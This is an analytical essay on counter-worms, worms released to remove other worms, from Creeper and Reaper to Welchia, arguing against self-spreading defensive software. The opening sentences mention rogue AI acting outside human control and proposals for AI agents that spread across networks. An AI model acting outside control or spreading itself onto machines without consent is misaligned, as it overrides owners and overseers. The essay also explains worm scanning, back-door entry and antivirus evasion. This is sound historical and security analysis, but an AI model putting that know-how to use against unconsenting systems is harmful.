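# Counter-worms from Welchia to Hajime and the case against defensive software that spreads itself

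## Worms, patches and the idea of a counter-worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without human help. A counter-worm is a worm that somebody releases to remove, block or patch against another worm. The best-known example is Welchia, which spread in August 2003 to remove the Blaster worm. Linux.Wifatch, which became public in 2015, and Hajime, which appeared in 2016, entered routers, cameras and other internet-connected appliances (IoT devices) and blocked competing malware. Nobody asked the owners' permission in any of these cases. Several recent proposals would release AI agents that spread across networks to find and remove rogue AI, meaning AI systems that act outside human control in ways their developers and users did not intend.

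### How a worm spreads

A worm running on one machine finds another machine, enters it, transfers a copy of itself and starts that copy, which repeats the cycle. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) divides this cycle into target discovery, the carrier that moves the code across, and activation. It adds the payload, which is whatever the code does apart from spreading, such as deleting files or installing a security fix.

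Worms usually find targets by scanning, or sending packets to many addresses to look for vulnerable machines. To get in, a worm uses an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of a software flaw. The fastest worms attack services that are always on, such as web servers, so their code runs as soon as the exploit arrives, without anyone having to click on anything.

Random scanning wastes most of its probes, but it can still spread a worm very quickly. Code Red, a 2001 worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software, compromised about 360,000 machines, which Weaver and colleagues estimate took roughly 12 hours. The internet's older addressing scheme has about 4.3 billion addresses, so a copy trying them at random would need about 12,000 attempts on average to hit one of those machines. The worm still spreads quickly because every new copy scans too. Growth is exponential at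 first, at a rate proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, and slows once most of the vulnerable machines that copies find are already infected. With a scanner that sent probes as fast as each machine's connection allowed, instead of waiting for replies, Code Red could have infected the same number of machines in under 15 minutes.

Unlike a worm, a virus attaches itself to a file or program, so it normally needs a user to open or run something before it can spread. Weaver and colleagues concede that the distinction is not sharp. Neither word implies malice, although everyday usage leans that way. InformIT's *Strategies of Computer Worms*, for example, opens with a dictionary entry in which a worm "typically" has a detrimental effect. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev argues that a virus is a program that replicates, and that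 malice is neither necessary nor sufficient for the name. The definition matters because a helpful worm would be a contradiction in terms if worms were harmful by definition.

A botnet is a set of compromised machines controlled by a common operator. Worms can build botnets, but so can malicious email attachments, and a worm creates no botnet if its author keeps no channel to the copies. Operators want botnets for the attacks that large numbers of machines make possible. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) lists floods of traffic that knock services offline, the theft or corruption of sensitive data, and subtler disruption of the network.

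In the simplest arrangement, the operator sends commands from one central server, which defenders can seize. Peer-to-peer control needs no central server because the infected machines pass commands and updates among themselves. Weaver and colleagues point out that when each copy of the worm can also supply the code for the next one, taking a single source off the internet no longer stops the spread.

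### The gap between publishing a patch and installing it

A patch is a software change that closes a flaw, but it protects a machine only once the owner or an automatic updater installs it. Weaver and colleagues say many patches stay uninstalled because of neglect or caution. A patch can break other software, so many institutions let several accumulate, test them together and install them all at once. This is sensible, but it leaves known flaws open until the testing is finished.

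Patching has changed less since 2003 than one might hope. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. Botnet operators joined in two days after the release, according to *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026). *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the people who ran the servers spent the day working out whether they had PHP at all, where to get the fix, and how to check that they had it. Servers on the older branches,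 8.1 and below, had no official fix to install, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*.

Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass hacks was "largely averted", and Kovacs could find no confirmed break-in as of 23 October. A patch gap is therefore a risk but not a certain catastrophe, at least where professionals run most of the machines and the warning is prominent enough. Home users, forgotten servers and appliances whose owners do not know there is a computer inside are harder to protect because no warning reaches them.

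Those machines make a counter-worm tempting. A speaker at the hacker conference DEFCON, quoted in Computerworld's *DEFCON*, argued that protecting individual PCs was no longer enough and that somebody had to "immunize the Internet as a whole". He said most users did not update their antivirus software often enough, so protection had to spread the way viruses do, and he compared the scheme to the vaccines for smallpox and polio. The comparison is a little generous, since most vaccines do not pass from person to person and doctors generally get consent first. But the underlying observation is sound, because a worm reaches exactly the machines whose owners have not patched the flaw it uses.

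The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks counter-worms are a terrible idea, but in *Benevolent Worms* he describes their appeal better than most of their supporters do. Getting people to patch takes negotiation, pleading and manual labour. A counter-worm would replace that work with enjoyable programming, and he sees some poetry in turning a weapon against itself.

### Six things a counter-worm has to get right

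A counter-worm has more to do than the worm it pursues, and each of its steps can fail in its own way.

1. Find the machine. Most designs scan for it, and those probes can add to traffic that is already choking the network.
2. Enter it. The way in is usually the flaw that the first worm used, or a back door that the first worm left open; entry into a machine that the first worm already holds is a takeover. An exploit that works cleanly on one version of the software may crash another, and no author can test every system the program will meet.
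3. Remove the rival. This means stopping the running program and deleting whatever would restart it. Code written against one version of the first worm may miss the next version, or delete something the owner needs.
4. Close the hole. The counter-worm installs the vendor's patch or, where none exists, blocks the route by which the first worm came in. Either change may break software that the owner depends on.
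5. Spread onward. The cleaned machine starts to look for others. Any mistake in the earlier steps now travels with every copy.
6. Stop. The program needs an expiry date, some test for when the work is done, or a kill switch, which is a built-in means of stopping every copy. If that fails, the counter-worm outlives the first worm and becomes the infection that administrators have to clean up.

Some of these failures have known remedies. CRClean, a counter-worm that its author never released, did not scan for targets. According to Weaver and colleagues, it waited until a machine infected with Code Red II probed it, then attacked that machine, removed Code Red II and installed itself. To shut such a program down, Bontchev suggests a "terminate yourself" message with a digital signature, which proves cryptographically who sent it. Without the signature, any outsider could switch the program off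 on a site that had come to rely on it.

A counter-worm can remove a rival worm without patching the machines the rival has not yet reached. *Encounter-based worms* (Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy, 2007) distinguishes the two tasks in a mathematical model of worms that pass between phones by short-range radio. It calls removing the rival "termination" and patching machines not yet infected "vaccination". An "aggressive" counter-worm does both, while a "conservative" one enters only machines that the first worm has already infected. In the model, a conservative counter-worm never secures the whole population, because the clean machines stay open to attack.

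To vaccinate, a counter-worm has to break into machines that are not yet infected, so some owners suffer an intrusion they might otherwise have escaped. The model leaves out this harm. In the model, the transfer also works whenever two phones meet. This means that finding and entering, in the terms of the list above, always succeed, so the results are a best case for the counter-worm.

### Vendor updates and remote clean-ups

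People often group counter-worms with two other ways of changing software on distant machines. One is the patch that a vendor pushes to its own customers. Microsoft or an antivirus firm sends the new code from servers it controls to machines whose owners chose the product, using the product's own update channel. The patch does not have to break into a machine, and a patched machine does not search for others to patch.

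Early writers defined viruses so broadly that the boundary has caused confusion. Bontchev describes a company network where every PC that logs in must run the latest antivirus scanner, and the scanner copies its new version to any PC that lacks it. This scanner is a virus under the computer scientist Fred Cohen's formal definition. Bontchev defends it as a good one because the company owns the network, the software replaces only old copies of itself, and users may refuse the update, though they then cannot log in. Automatic antivirus updating is now ordinary practice, as WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) remarked, and hardly anybody thinks of it as viral. Its success is weak evidence for counter-worms, because they lack nearly every feature Bontchev relied on to defend the scanner.

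The other is a remote clean-up that does not spread. An outsider does change machines without their owners' agreement, but sends the change to each of them from one place. Police forces have done this under court orders. The Hacker News' *Researchers Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater* (2026) describes a private operation by the Dutch firm Eye Security. Time4Popcorn, an abandoned app for streaming pirated films, had left behind a background updater that installed whatever it received, with full privileges and without checking the sender. Eye registered the lapsed web address that the updater contacted and received about 50 requests a second, from what it later estimated were 2.5 to 3 million Windows computers and about 300,000 Macs. Anyone else who registered the right address could have turned those machines into a botnet.

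Eye took legal advice and then, from November 2025 to March 2026, answered the requests with an update that stopped and disabled the updater. It deleted no files and collected no data. Antivirus products soon flagged it as malware, understandably, but every blocked copy left a vulnerable updater running. Eye therefore reworked the code until only one scanner flagged it, as malware authors do for other reasons. By 1 March the daily number of updates had fallen by 98%, and Eye stopped because it judged the remainder too small to interest a botnet operator. It needed no kill switch because the updated machines did not pass the update on.

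The owner's consent and self-propagation are separate matters. A vendor's update normally has consent and does not spread itself. Eye's operation did not spread itself either, but it lacked consent, and a counter-worm usually spreads itself without consent. Objections to Eye's conduct on grounds of consent therefore apply to Welchia as well, but only Welchia raises the worry about copies that nobody can recall. Eye's clean-up depended on millions of machines calling an address that a stranger could register. Peer-to-peer control gives defenders no such address, and a neglected camera with an open flaw may not be contacting any address.

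### Whether a good purpose is enough

Schneier argues that a good purpose doesn't make self-propagation acceptable, whatever the payload. Good software distribution, he says, lets people choose their options, adapts the installation to the machine, is easy to stop or undo, and keeps a record of what was installed where. A successful worm is small, quiet and hard to contain, and it runs regardless of what the user wants. These requirements conflict, so making a program a better worm makes it a worse way to distribute software, and vice versa.

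Part of that argument depends on how people wrote worms at the time. Weaver and colleagues mention Hybris, which fetched new modules from public newsgroups and checked them cryptographically before running them, and they expected that bugs in controllable worms could be fixed after release. A worm therefore need not be crude or beyond its author's control. The objection about consent is harder to answer. Bontchev proposes that the program enter only machines whose owners have sent a signed invitation, and otherwise do nothing. This meets most of the objections, but an owner attentive enough to send an invitation would probably have installed the patch already. The neglected machines, which were the reason for wanting a counter-worm, would stay unpatched.

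A defender of counter-worms therefore has to say that entry without consent is sometimes right. The best argument is that an unpatched machine, once part of a botnet, harms people who had no say in how its owner looked after it. That argument is serious, but it would justify Eye's method as much as Welchia's. To justify a worm, the defender must also show that only self-copying software can reach the neglected machines, and that the copies will do less damage than the infection they were meant to end.

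## The first helpful worms and the first objections, 1971 to 2001

### Creeper and Reaper

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a program called Creeper that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start to print a file, stop, connect to another machine with the same operating system, and transfer itself there with its files and its current state. It ran on one machine at a time. Ray Tomlinson, better known for inventing email, wrote a version that sometimes copied itself as well. He then wrote Reaper, which moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and shutting them down.

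In popular accounts, Reaper rescues computers from Creeper. In the version reprinted in Coding Horror's *Core War*, Creeper multiplied at a corporate laboratory until it crowded out useful programs, and Reaper destroyed every copy and then itself. But Tomlinson recalled in OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014) that Creeper could have visited no more than 28 machines, whose operators were collaborators, and that the programmers ran it only a few times and it caused no problems. He wrote Reaper "purely to get the satisfaction of having done it".

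Neither program broke into anything, because the operators had agreed to install software that accepted a travelling program, unpacked it and started it. Reaper may not have been a worm in the strict sense, since Shoch and Hupp describe it as moving and do not mention copying. But Tomlinson still had to work out how to tell when the job was finished, a problem every later counter-worm shares. With 28 machines, Reaper could keep a list and visit them all, unless the network became disconnected, but there is no such list for the internet. When the interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could clear malware from today's networks, Tomlinson said that after about 45 seconds of thought he did not think it practical.

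### The Xerox worms, and the night one ran out of control

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which had more than 100 networked Alto computers, many of them idle at night. They wanted to use the idle machines together as one large computer. Their worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine and storing the number of machines the worm should occupy. If a segment disappeared, the others found a replacement.

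To recruit a machine, a segment sent short queries to one address after another until it found an idle Alto. It then sent a request for that Alto to restart over the network and load the segment's program. An Alto running another program could not be forced to restart over the network. Shoch and Hupp also left out the code needed to write to a disk, so a worm could not damage files on a disk left in the drive. One worm placed wake-up calls by telephone, another computed animation frames, and a third tested the network connections between as many as 120 machines.

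One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When somebody restarted one, it briefly ran its usual memory test before the worm loaded itself again and crashed it. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines. Every machine it reached crashed instead of joining the worm, so the surviving segments kept searching for more machines. Nobody could tell which machines those segments were on, and some machines were in locked rooms.

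The researchers had built in a kill switch. A separate control program sent out a packet that stopped every segment, whatever it was doing. About 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

Even a worm that was working correctly could grow too large. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and somebody disconnects the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as lost and starts a replacement. When the cable is reconnected, there are two worms. Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information, and a segment that kept failing to receive reports shut itself down. They also wrote a "worm watcher" that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that passed a size limit.

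Accounts differ on how this ended. Bontchev writes that worms left running overnight often got out of control, which forced the researchers to stop. Shoch and Hupp say that after the initial test period the worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, one of them after more than a month. Shoch and Hupp's account is probably more reliable because it is first-hand, though they had some interest in reporting success. Either way, the users' cooperation did nothing to prevent the runaway. The kill switch worked because the laboratory ran the whole network and one packet could reach every copy, neither of which is true for someone who releases a worm on the internet.

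### Cohen's case for useful viruses

Fred Cohen argued that self-replicating programs could do legitimate work. His first example, from 1984, was a virus that compressed the programs it infected, to save disk space. By 1991 he had a more careful proposal, a "maintenance" program that would copy itself around a network and delete temporary files. It would enter a machine only if the administrator had created an invitation file there with an agreed name. Each copy would record the work it had done, and a built-in rule would remove ineffective copies to keep the population at a useful size. Administrators could shut the whole system down by deleting the invitation files.

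Cohen also offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus. He had not paid it when *Are There Good Viruses?* described the offer.

Bontchev treats the maintenance program as the best of the early proposals but still rejects it. A file name does not prove who created the file. The copies were simple scripts, so an attacker could easily remove the check for an invitation. And every machine can delete its own temporary files on a schedule, so the copying adds network traffic and risk with no benefit.

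Other people's attempts were worse. Mark Ludwig, who wrote books on virus writing, published a virus that encrypted disks to protect their owners' privacy, but Bontchev found it practical only with automatic spreading turned off. The programs most like counter-worms were "anti-virus viruses". Den_Zuko, for example, removed the Brain virus and put itself in its place. Users regarded such programs as one more infection.

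### Bontchev's twelve objections

Bontchev gathered his objections by asking people on Virus-L, an electronic forum about viruses, why they disliked the idea. He sorted the answers into six technical objections, four ethical or legal ones and two psychological ones. Some would apply even to a worm that every computer's owner had agreed to, like the ones at Xerox. Others would apply even to an uninvited program that never copies itself, like Eye Security's clean-up.

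Four of the technical objections depend on self-propagation:

- Control: the author cannot direct the program after release. It may reach a machine that did not exist when the author wrote it, so testing can never be complete.
- Bugs: an author who discovers a mistake later has to find and replace every copy.
- Resources: copies use up disk space, memory and processor time. The author of the 1988 Internet Worm did not design it to be destructive, yet its copies practically brought down a large part of the internet. Consent matters here too, because owners resent even small unauthorised use.
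- Effectiveness: if an ordinary program can do the same job, copying only adds risk. Better engineering of the worm does not answer this.

The other two are mostly about unexpected changes to a machine. Bontchev calls one recognition. Some security software raises an alarm whenever a program file changes, and a false alarm does as much harm as a real infection because people waste the same time investigating it. Antivirus products flagged Eye's update even though it did not spread, but an owner who has agreed to a change can tell the software to expect it.

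The last technical objection is compatibility, since some programs check themselves at startup and refuse to run if anything has altered them. Asking the user for permission first does not fully solve this. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer where the request delays an urgent program and a patient dies. The example is contrived, but many machines run unattended.

Among the legal and ethical objections, only unauthorised modification depends purely on consent. Changing other people's data without permission is illegal in many countries, even if the change is beneficial. Bontchev's objection about copyright and ownership is that altering a program may void the owner's right to support. He describes a lawyer with impaired sight who relied on software that enlarged text. When a fairly harmless virus infected the lawyer's machine, the software's maker refused to help until the infection was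 gone and the lawyer had reinstalled clean originals. A program that did not spread could cause the same problem, and the owner's consent would not oblige the maker to give support.

The remaining two objections in this group, misuse and responsibility, depend on self-propagation. An attacker who adds harmful code to a "good" virus already has a way to deliver it to a practically unlimited number of machines. And if experts call some viruses beneficial, irresponsible virus writers gain an excuse. According to Bontchev, such writers were already quoting Cohen, often without bothering to understand him.

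The first psychological objection is loss of trust. People want to feel in control of their computers, and an uninvited program takes that feeling away. The second is that the word "virus" has a bad name, which would put people off even a useful program they could freely refuse. Bontchev attributes both objections largely to misunderstanding. That seems right about the word but too dismissive of the loss of trust, because an owner whose machine changes without permission has not misunderstood anything.

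### Bontchev's acceptable design

Consent alone would not answer most of these objections, so Bontchev's own design adds several restrictions. The program must be a self-contained worm that does not attach itself to other software. Its producer places it in a public repository and announces it in a signed message. An administrator who wants it posts a signed invitation that specifies the program, the site and how the program may enter. The nearest repository sends a copy, which must authenticate itself with a digital signature before it installs itself. If the administrator agrees, the site may pass the program on to neighbours who have also sent invitations.

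In Bontchev's design, administrators send out these invitations. Cohen had them leave a file for the worm to find, but many worms checking every machine for files could overload the network. Bontchev admitted in 1994 that his scheme needed a reliable way to distribute cryptographic keys, which did not yet exist. He also had no easy answer to the worry about giving virus writers an excuse. His design makes the worm close to a download service in which self-propagation is optional.

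### Cheese against Li0n, May 2001

The Cheese worm entered computers without their owners' permission. In March 2001, a worm called Li0n had attacked Linux servers through a flaw in BIND, a program that translates internet names into addresses. At least one version left a back door on port 10008, one of the numbered channels computers use for network connections. Anyone who connected to that port got a command prompt with full privileges, without a password. *Cheese Worm* (Lee, 2001), a message from South Korea's computer emergency team, dates the discovery of Cheese to about 14 May.

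CERT/CC's *The "cheese" Worm* (2001) describes how Cheese worked. It scanned partly random blocks of about 65,000 addresses for machines that accepted connections on port 10008. It sent each one commands to download a copy of the worm from the attacking machine, unpack it and run it. The new copy deleted every line that mentioned the command shell from the file listing the machine's services. It then tried to restart the program that reads the file, which would close the back door. After that it scanned for more machines until somebody killed it. A new copy exited if Cheese was already installed, but the worm had no expiry date.

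Cheese's author wrote in a code comment that they had created the worm "to try and do some good". In *Re: Port 10008*, Lewis (2001), an administrator at an internet provider, first took Cheese for a malicious program, but after reading the code he decided that the comment was probably true. Still, he called the worm "a kind of pointless noble effort", since intruders would probably break into the same machines again. Cheese closed the back door but did not patch BIND. Although it was meant to help owners, it also disguised itself as a web server and changed the dates on its files to match those of system files.

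Kevin Houle of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that tracks security incidents, told Computerworld in *New worm tries to fix infected Linux systems* that the repair was "very simplistic" and would not always work. In The Register's *‘Friendly’ Cheese worm reveals many compromised boxes* he added that Cheese would be easy to turn into something destructive. This is Bontchev's misuse objection, but it has less force than usual here because Li0n's back door was already open to anybody, and Cheese only supplied an automatic way of finding it. The search also caused trouble for other people. One administrator, whose message Lee quotes, complained that his firewall logs "went insane" overnight with connection attempts.

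### Code Green and CRClean against Code Red II

Code Red II appeared in August 2001. According to *New Worm On the Loose* (Olavsrud, 2001), it entered Microsoft's web server software in the same way as the original Code Red but carried a much more dangerous payload. It installed a back door on infected machines. Microsoft offered a clean-up program that did not spread. As Microsoft's *Tool to Remove Obvious Effects of the Code Red II Worm* explains, the program deleted the worm's files and restarted the machine to clear its memory, but owners still had to install the patch. An ordinary program could therefore do the cleaning, as Bontchev's effectiveness objection predicts, although it could not help owners who didn't know their servers were infected.

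On 1 September somebody using the name Herbert HexXer posted the code for Code Green to BugTraq, a security mailing list. LinuxSecurity's *Automatic Patching* describes Code Green as a repair for systems still infected with Code Red. Readers had to assemble the program themselves, and HexXer refused responsibility for any damage. Weaver and Ellis list Code Green as a counter-worm that was written, but Welchia as one that was released.

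Markus Kern published CRClean in another post, after deliberately breaking the code. Its takeovers go as follows:

1. CRClean runs on one machine and waits, without scanning.
2. A machine infected with Code Red II probes it, and the connection reveals the infected machine's address.
3. CRClean connects to that address and enters through the back door that Code Red II installed, as *Counter-Attacks for Cybersecurity Threats* explains. It therefore needs no exploit of its own.
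4. It removes Code Red II and installs a copy of itself.
5. The cleaned machine stops attacking others and waits for probes in its turn.

The second step works only if the address is genuine. In 1999, when attackers aimed a flood of packets at the World Trade Organization's website, the internet provider Conxion sent the packets back to them. This would not have worked if the attackers had forged their addresses. Code Red II could not forge its address as easily, because a web request needs a two-way connection.

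CRClean enters only machines that are already attacking others, and its activity falls as the worm disappears. It starts slowly, because a single copy has to wait until an infected machine happens to probe its address. Each takeover adds a listener but removes a scanner, so the last infected machines may be slow to find. The copies also remain after the probes stop, unless they have an expiry date. And CRClean still changes machines without their owners' consent, although self-defence is a better justification for it than for a worm that seeks out targets.

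Kern made casual misuse harder by breaking the code, though a competent programmer could presumably have repaired it. Welchia's author released a working worm in August 2003. Within days, in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), Nicholas Weaver called it "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

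## Welchia against Blaster, August 2003

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft published security bulletin MS03-026, with a patch for a flaw in the Windows Remote Procedure Call (RPC) service. Programs use RPC to request work from programs on other computers. *Nachi to the Rescue?* (Griffith, 2004) explains that the service did not properly check how much data it received. An over-long request overwrote other parts of the computer's memory, and a carefully written one could make the machine run the attacker's code with full privileges. RPC was on by default, so almost any unpatched PC running Windows 2000 or XP was open to attack.

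Donelan's talk to North American network operators, *A large-scale view of recent worm attacks*, lists two warnings each from the Department of Homeland Security and CERT/CC before the end of July, along with extensive press coverage. The Blaster worm appeared on 11 August, 26 days after the patch, and infected more than 100,000 computers in its first week. It entered each machine through the RPC flaw, copied itself across as msblast.exe, and scanned for more machines. Its copies were also programmed to flood windowsupdate.com, an address Microsoft used for patches, from 16 August, so Microsoft took the address out of service. Callers to Microsoft's free helpline waited two hours.

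On 13 August, someone on a security mailing list asked whether another worm could patch the machines. Bransfield (2003), in *The Welchia Worm*, quotes the question and one of the first replies, which warned that this would mean "breaking several laws". Welchia, which many sources call Nachi, was on the internet five days after the question.

### How Welchia worked

To find machines, Welchia took a block of 65,536 neighbouring addresses and sent each one a ping, a small packet that prompts the receiving computer to reply. It attacked only the addresses that answered, so it could scan quickly without trying exploits where there was no computer. Blaster skipped this check and tried to connect to its targets 20 at a time, which was slower.

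Welchia usually entered through the same RPC flaw as Blaster. It also carried an exploit for a flaw in IIS 5.0, Microsoft's web server software, in a component for editing web pages remotely. According to an analysis by the antivirus firm McAfee that Bransfield cites, the worm tried this second route only after 200,000 attempts on RPC. Because of this second exploit, a web server patched against Blaster could still catch Welchia, as Vincent Weafer of the antivirus firm Symantec warned in Naraine's *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (2003).

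After the exploit worked, the victim connected back to the attacking machine, usually on port 707, and received instructions to download the worm as dllhost.exe. If necessary, it also downloaded svchost.exe, an ordinary Windows file-transfer program that the new copy needed to spread. Both names belong to genuine Windows files stored in a different folder. Griffith found that the worm also copied the descriptions of real Windows services to make its own look legitimate. Cheese, another well-intentioned worm, had also been disguised by its author.

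Welchia then stopped any running program called msblast and deleted msblast.exe. This worked against the original Blaster but would have missed versions with other file names, such as teekids.exe.

Next, the worm downloaded Microsoft's patch for the RPC flaw, installed it and restarted the computer. *MSBLAST.D (W32/Nachi) Worm* records this on a honeypot, a machine that researchers leave exposed to attract attacks. The honeypot logged the patch at 15:17:39 on 19 August. It restarted, began logging again at 15:19:12, and sent its first ping ten seconds later. A user would have had little or no chance to save work before the restart.

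Welchia deleted its services and its own file when the infected computer's clock reached 2004. Some accounts add a limit of 120 days, but Help Net Security's *New Worm Installs Security Patches* and the Trend Micro analysis that Bransfield reprints both mention only the year. The difference is small, since a machine infected on 18 August would have reached 120 days on 16 December.

The expiry date largely worked. InformIT reproduces one researcher's honeypot counts, which show Welchia's activity dropping suddenly at the start of 2004. The other honeypot recorded a more gradual fall and still received several thousand pings a day in January. One likely reason is that the worm checked the date when it started up, so an infected computer left running over the New Year might have kept sending pings until its next restart. Infected computers with the wrong date would have kept sending them too.

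### Which machines it could patch

Welchia had eight download links for the patch. According to F-Secure, another antivirus firm, they covered the English, Korean and two Chinese versions of Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Welchia therefore did not patch German, French or Japanese copies of Windows. It could still infect those computers, delete Blaster and use them to attack other machines. When Welchia removed itself in 2004, they were as vulnerable as before.

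Welchia did not protect Windows NT 4.0 or Windows Server 2003, which also had the RPC flaw. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* (2003) reports no confirmed infections on either system.

Patching could fail even when the version and language were right. Many companies let their PCs reach the web only through a proxy, an intermediate server that each program has to be set up to use. Griffith points out that Welchia ignored the computer's proxy settings, so on those networks the download failed but the worm scanned anyway.

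The worm also did not check whether a computer had the service pack (a bundle of earlier updates) that the patch required. Bransfield handled an outbreak at an American government organisation that began with an engineer's laptop. The engineer had installed the RPC patch himself, but without the service pack, which a government download page had failed to list as a requirement, and the laptop caught Welchia anyway. Since a professional made this mistake on his own laptop, a worm that never checked must have made it on many other computers.

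Microsoft warned that the worm "improperly installs" the patch, which could leave the computer vulnerable and interfere with a later attempt to install the patch properly. The worm's version also did not appear in the Windows list of installed programs. Microsoft told administrators to delete a registry entry, if they found one, and install the patches again. It also noted that good practice was to reinstall a compromised computer completely, which would remove the worm's patch.

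Welchia also fixed only one of the two flaws it used. A web server it had entered through IIS remained open to attackers using the same route. On 10 September Microsoft published another bulletin, MS03-039, with a patch that replaced the one from July. Welchia had no link to the new patch, so within a month owners had to update even the computers it had patched.

### The arithmetic of the ping flood

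In the honeypot record, the infected machine sends 77 pings to consecutive addresses in 0.82 seconds, or about 93 a second. A trace from a different network, in Bransfield's paper, works out to about 105 addresses a second. Each ping was 92 bytes. At 93 pings a second, one machine covers a block of 65,536 addresses in just under 12 minutes and sends about 6 megabytes. Its traffic is about 68,000 bits a second (93 × 92 × 8). That would fill a dial-up connection, but it is less than a thousandth of the 100 million bits a second that an ordinary office network of the time could carry.

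Infected machines did not divide the work among themselves. Three hundred of them in the same block would each sweep all 65,536 addresses, so every address would receive 300 pings. The totals grow in proportion:

| Infected machines | Pings per second | Traffic, in megabits per second | Pings in one full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 0.07 | 65,536 |
| 35 | 3,255 | 2.4 | 2.3 million |
| 300 | 27,900 | 20.5 | 19.7 million |
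| 500 | 46,500 | 34.2 | 32.8 million |

Welchia strained routers more through the number of packets it sent than through the bandwidth they used. Three hundred infected machines sent about 20.5 megabits a second, a fifth of a 100-megabit link, which alone would have slowed the network only a little. But a router has to look up where to send each packet, and that takes about as much work for a small packet as for a large one. Welchia's small packets came to 27,900 a second, roughly sixteen times the 1,700 or so needed to carry the same data in 1,500-byte packets.

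Forwarding a packet to a new destination took more processing. Cisco's *Nachi Worm Mitigation Recommendations* (2003) explains that, on routers without a newer forwarding method switched on, the main processor handled the first packet to each destination and stored the route so that later packets could take a faster path. This works well for normal traffic, in which a PC exchanges many packets with a few servers. Welchia sent one ping to an address and moved on to the next, so a large share of its packets took the slow path. The stored routes also used up memory, and Cisco reported memory failures as well as overloaded processors.

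Many of the addresses Welchia pinged had no computer behind them. A router that could not deliver a ping might send back an error message, which added to its work. Cisco advised customers to turn off or limit these replies.

Measurements from a conference of Asian and Pacific network operators in Seoul provide a rough check on these figures. Smith (2003), in *Catching Worms at APNIC16*, measured about 4 megabits a second in one direction and 3 in the other on a wireless network with a nominal capacity of 11. About 2 megabits a second of pings were arriving from outside. Smith thought that 30 to 40 of the 180 machines on the network caught a worm. Thirty-five machines sending at the honeypot's rate would produce 2.4 megabits a second, which is the right order of magnitude, although his count covers the whole week and not just the afternoon when he measured the traffic. The wireless network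 stopped working at a load well below its nominal capacity, partly because wireless equipment spends a fixed amount of time on every packet, however small.

Smith's diary also separates the effects of the two worms unusually well, and on the network he describes, Welchia was more disruptive than Blaster. On Monday 18 August the network was performing "poorly", and he traced the problem to Blaster on the PCs in the terminal room. On Tuesday afternoon the wireless network stopped completely, and this time the traffic was Welchia's pings. He blocked all pings and the network became usable again.

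Welchia checked for a reply before attacking a machine, so administrators could easily protect machines by stopping them from replying. But Cisco warned that filters could interfere with network monitoring, and that blocking the worm's file-transfer method could stop some routers and internet telephones from starting up. Some of the disruption in August 2003 may therefore have come from hurried attempts to keep Welchia out.

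### Why internal networks suffered most

According to Trend Micro, Welchia first scanned the block of addresses containing the infected computer and then three adjacent blocks. At 93 pings a second, this would take about 47 minutes. It then chose a block from a built-in list of about 75, which Donelan places in China or perhaps the wider Asia-Pacific region. After that, it tried addresses within certain ranges. The list and the choice of patches suggest that the author had East Asian networks particularly in mind.

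A large organisation might own an entire block of 65,536 addresses and divide it into segments of 256. In that case, 65,280 of Welchia's first 65,536 pings would leave the infected machine's segment and pass through the organisation's internal routers, but none would need to reach the internet. Many other organisations used private addresses, which work only inside a network, and the neighbouring blocks that Welchia scanned there could all be private too. A firewall at the network's boundary did not stop this traffic once someone had brought a single infected laptop inside.

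Welchia's scanning pattern also hid it from outside observers. Researchers often measure worms with network telescopes, which are blocks of unused addresses where any arriving traffic is suspicious. A worm that scans at random will soon reach such a block, but Welchia first scanned addresses near its host's own and then favoured particular ranges. Donelan warned that telescopes "wouldn't see many infections", and that the worm did not affect all networks equally. The scale on his chart of pings, measured at the edge of a network, runs to 180,000 a second. About 1,900 machines pinging at the honeypot's rate would produce that many.

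These measurements suggest that a counter-worm is hard to supervise from outside. Welchia's author could have watched the public internet, seen a moderate rise in traffic and concluded that everything was going well.

### The damage, and which worm caused it

On 19 August Symantec raised Welchia from level two to level four on its five-level threat scale, citing severe disruption inside large companies. ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003) reports that Symantec complained the worm was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. News reports from that week often conflate the two worms, and a third outbreak, the email virus Sobig.F, began at almost the same time.

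The clearest case is the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, because Blaster had not got in. Its antivirus software already recognised Blaster, but Symantec had no update for Welchia until the night of Monday 18 August, after the worm had affected thousands of computers. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* reports that web services on 50,000 PCs nearly stopped, and that email and some shared drives also suffered. Welchia affected only the unclassified part of the network, which had 96,815 users according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm*. The Navy said it had contained the worm within about two days.

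The Navy was testing Microsoft's patch, because earlier patches had caused problems, and was preparing to install it that week. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's deputy directors, said that erring on the side of caution usually rewards you and "sometimes it penalizes you". On every machine it patched, Welchia overrode the Navy's decision to test first. But a malicious program using the same flaw could have done far worse, and the Navy would have been just as exposed to it.

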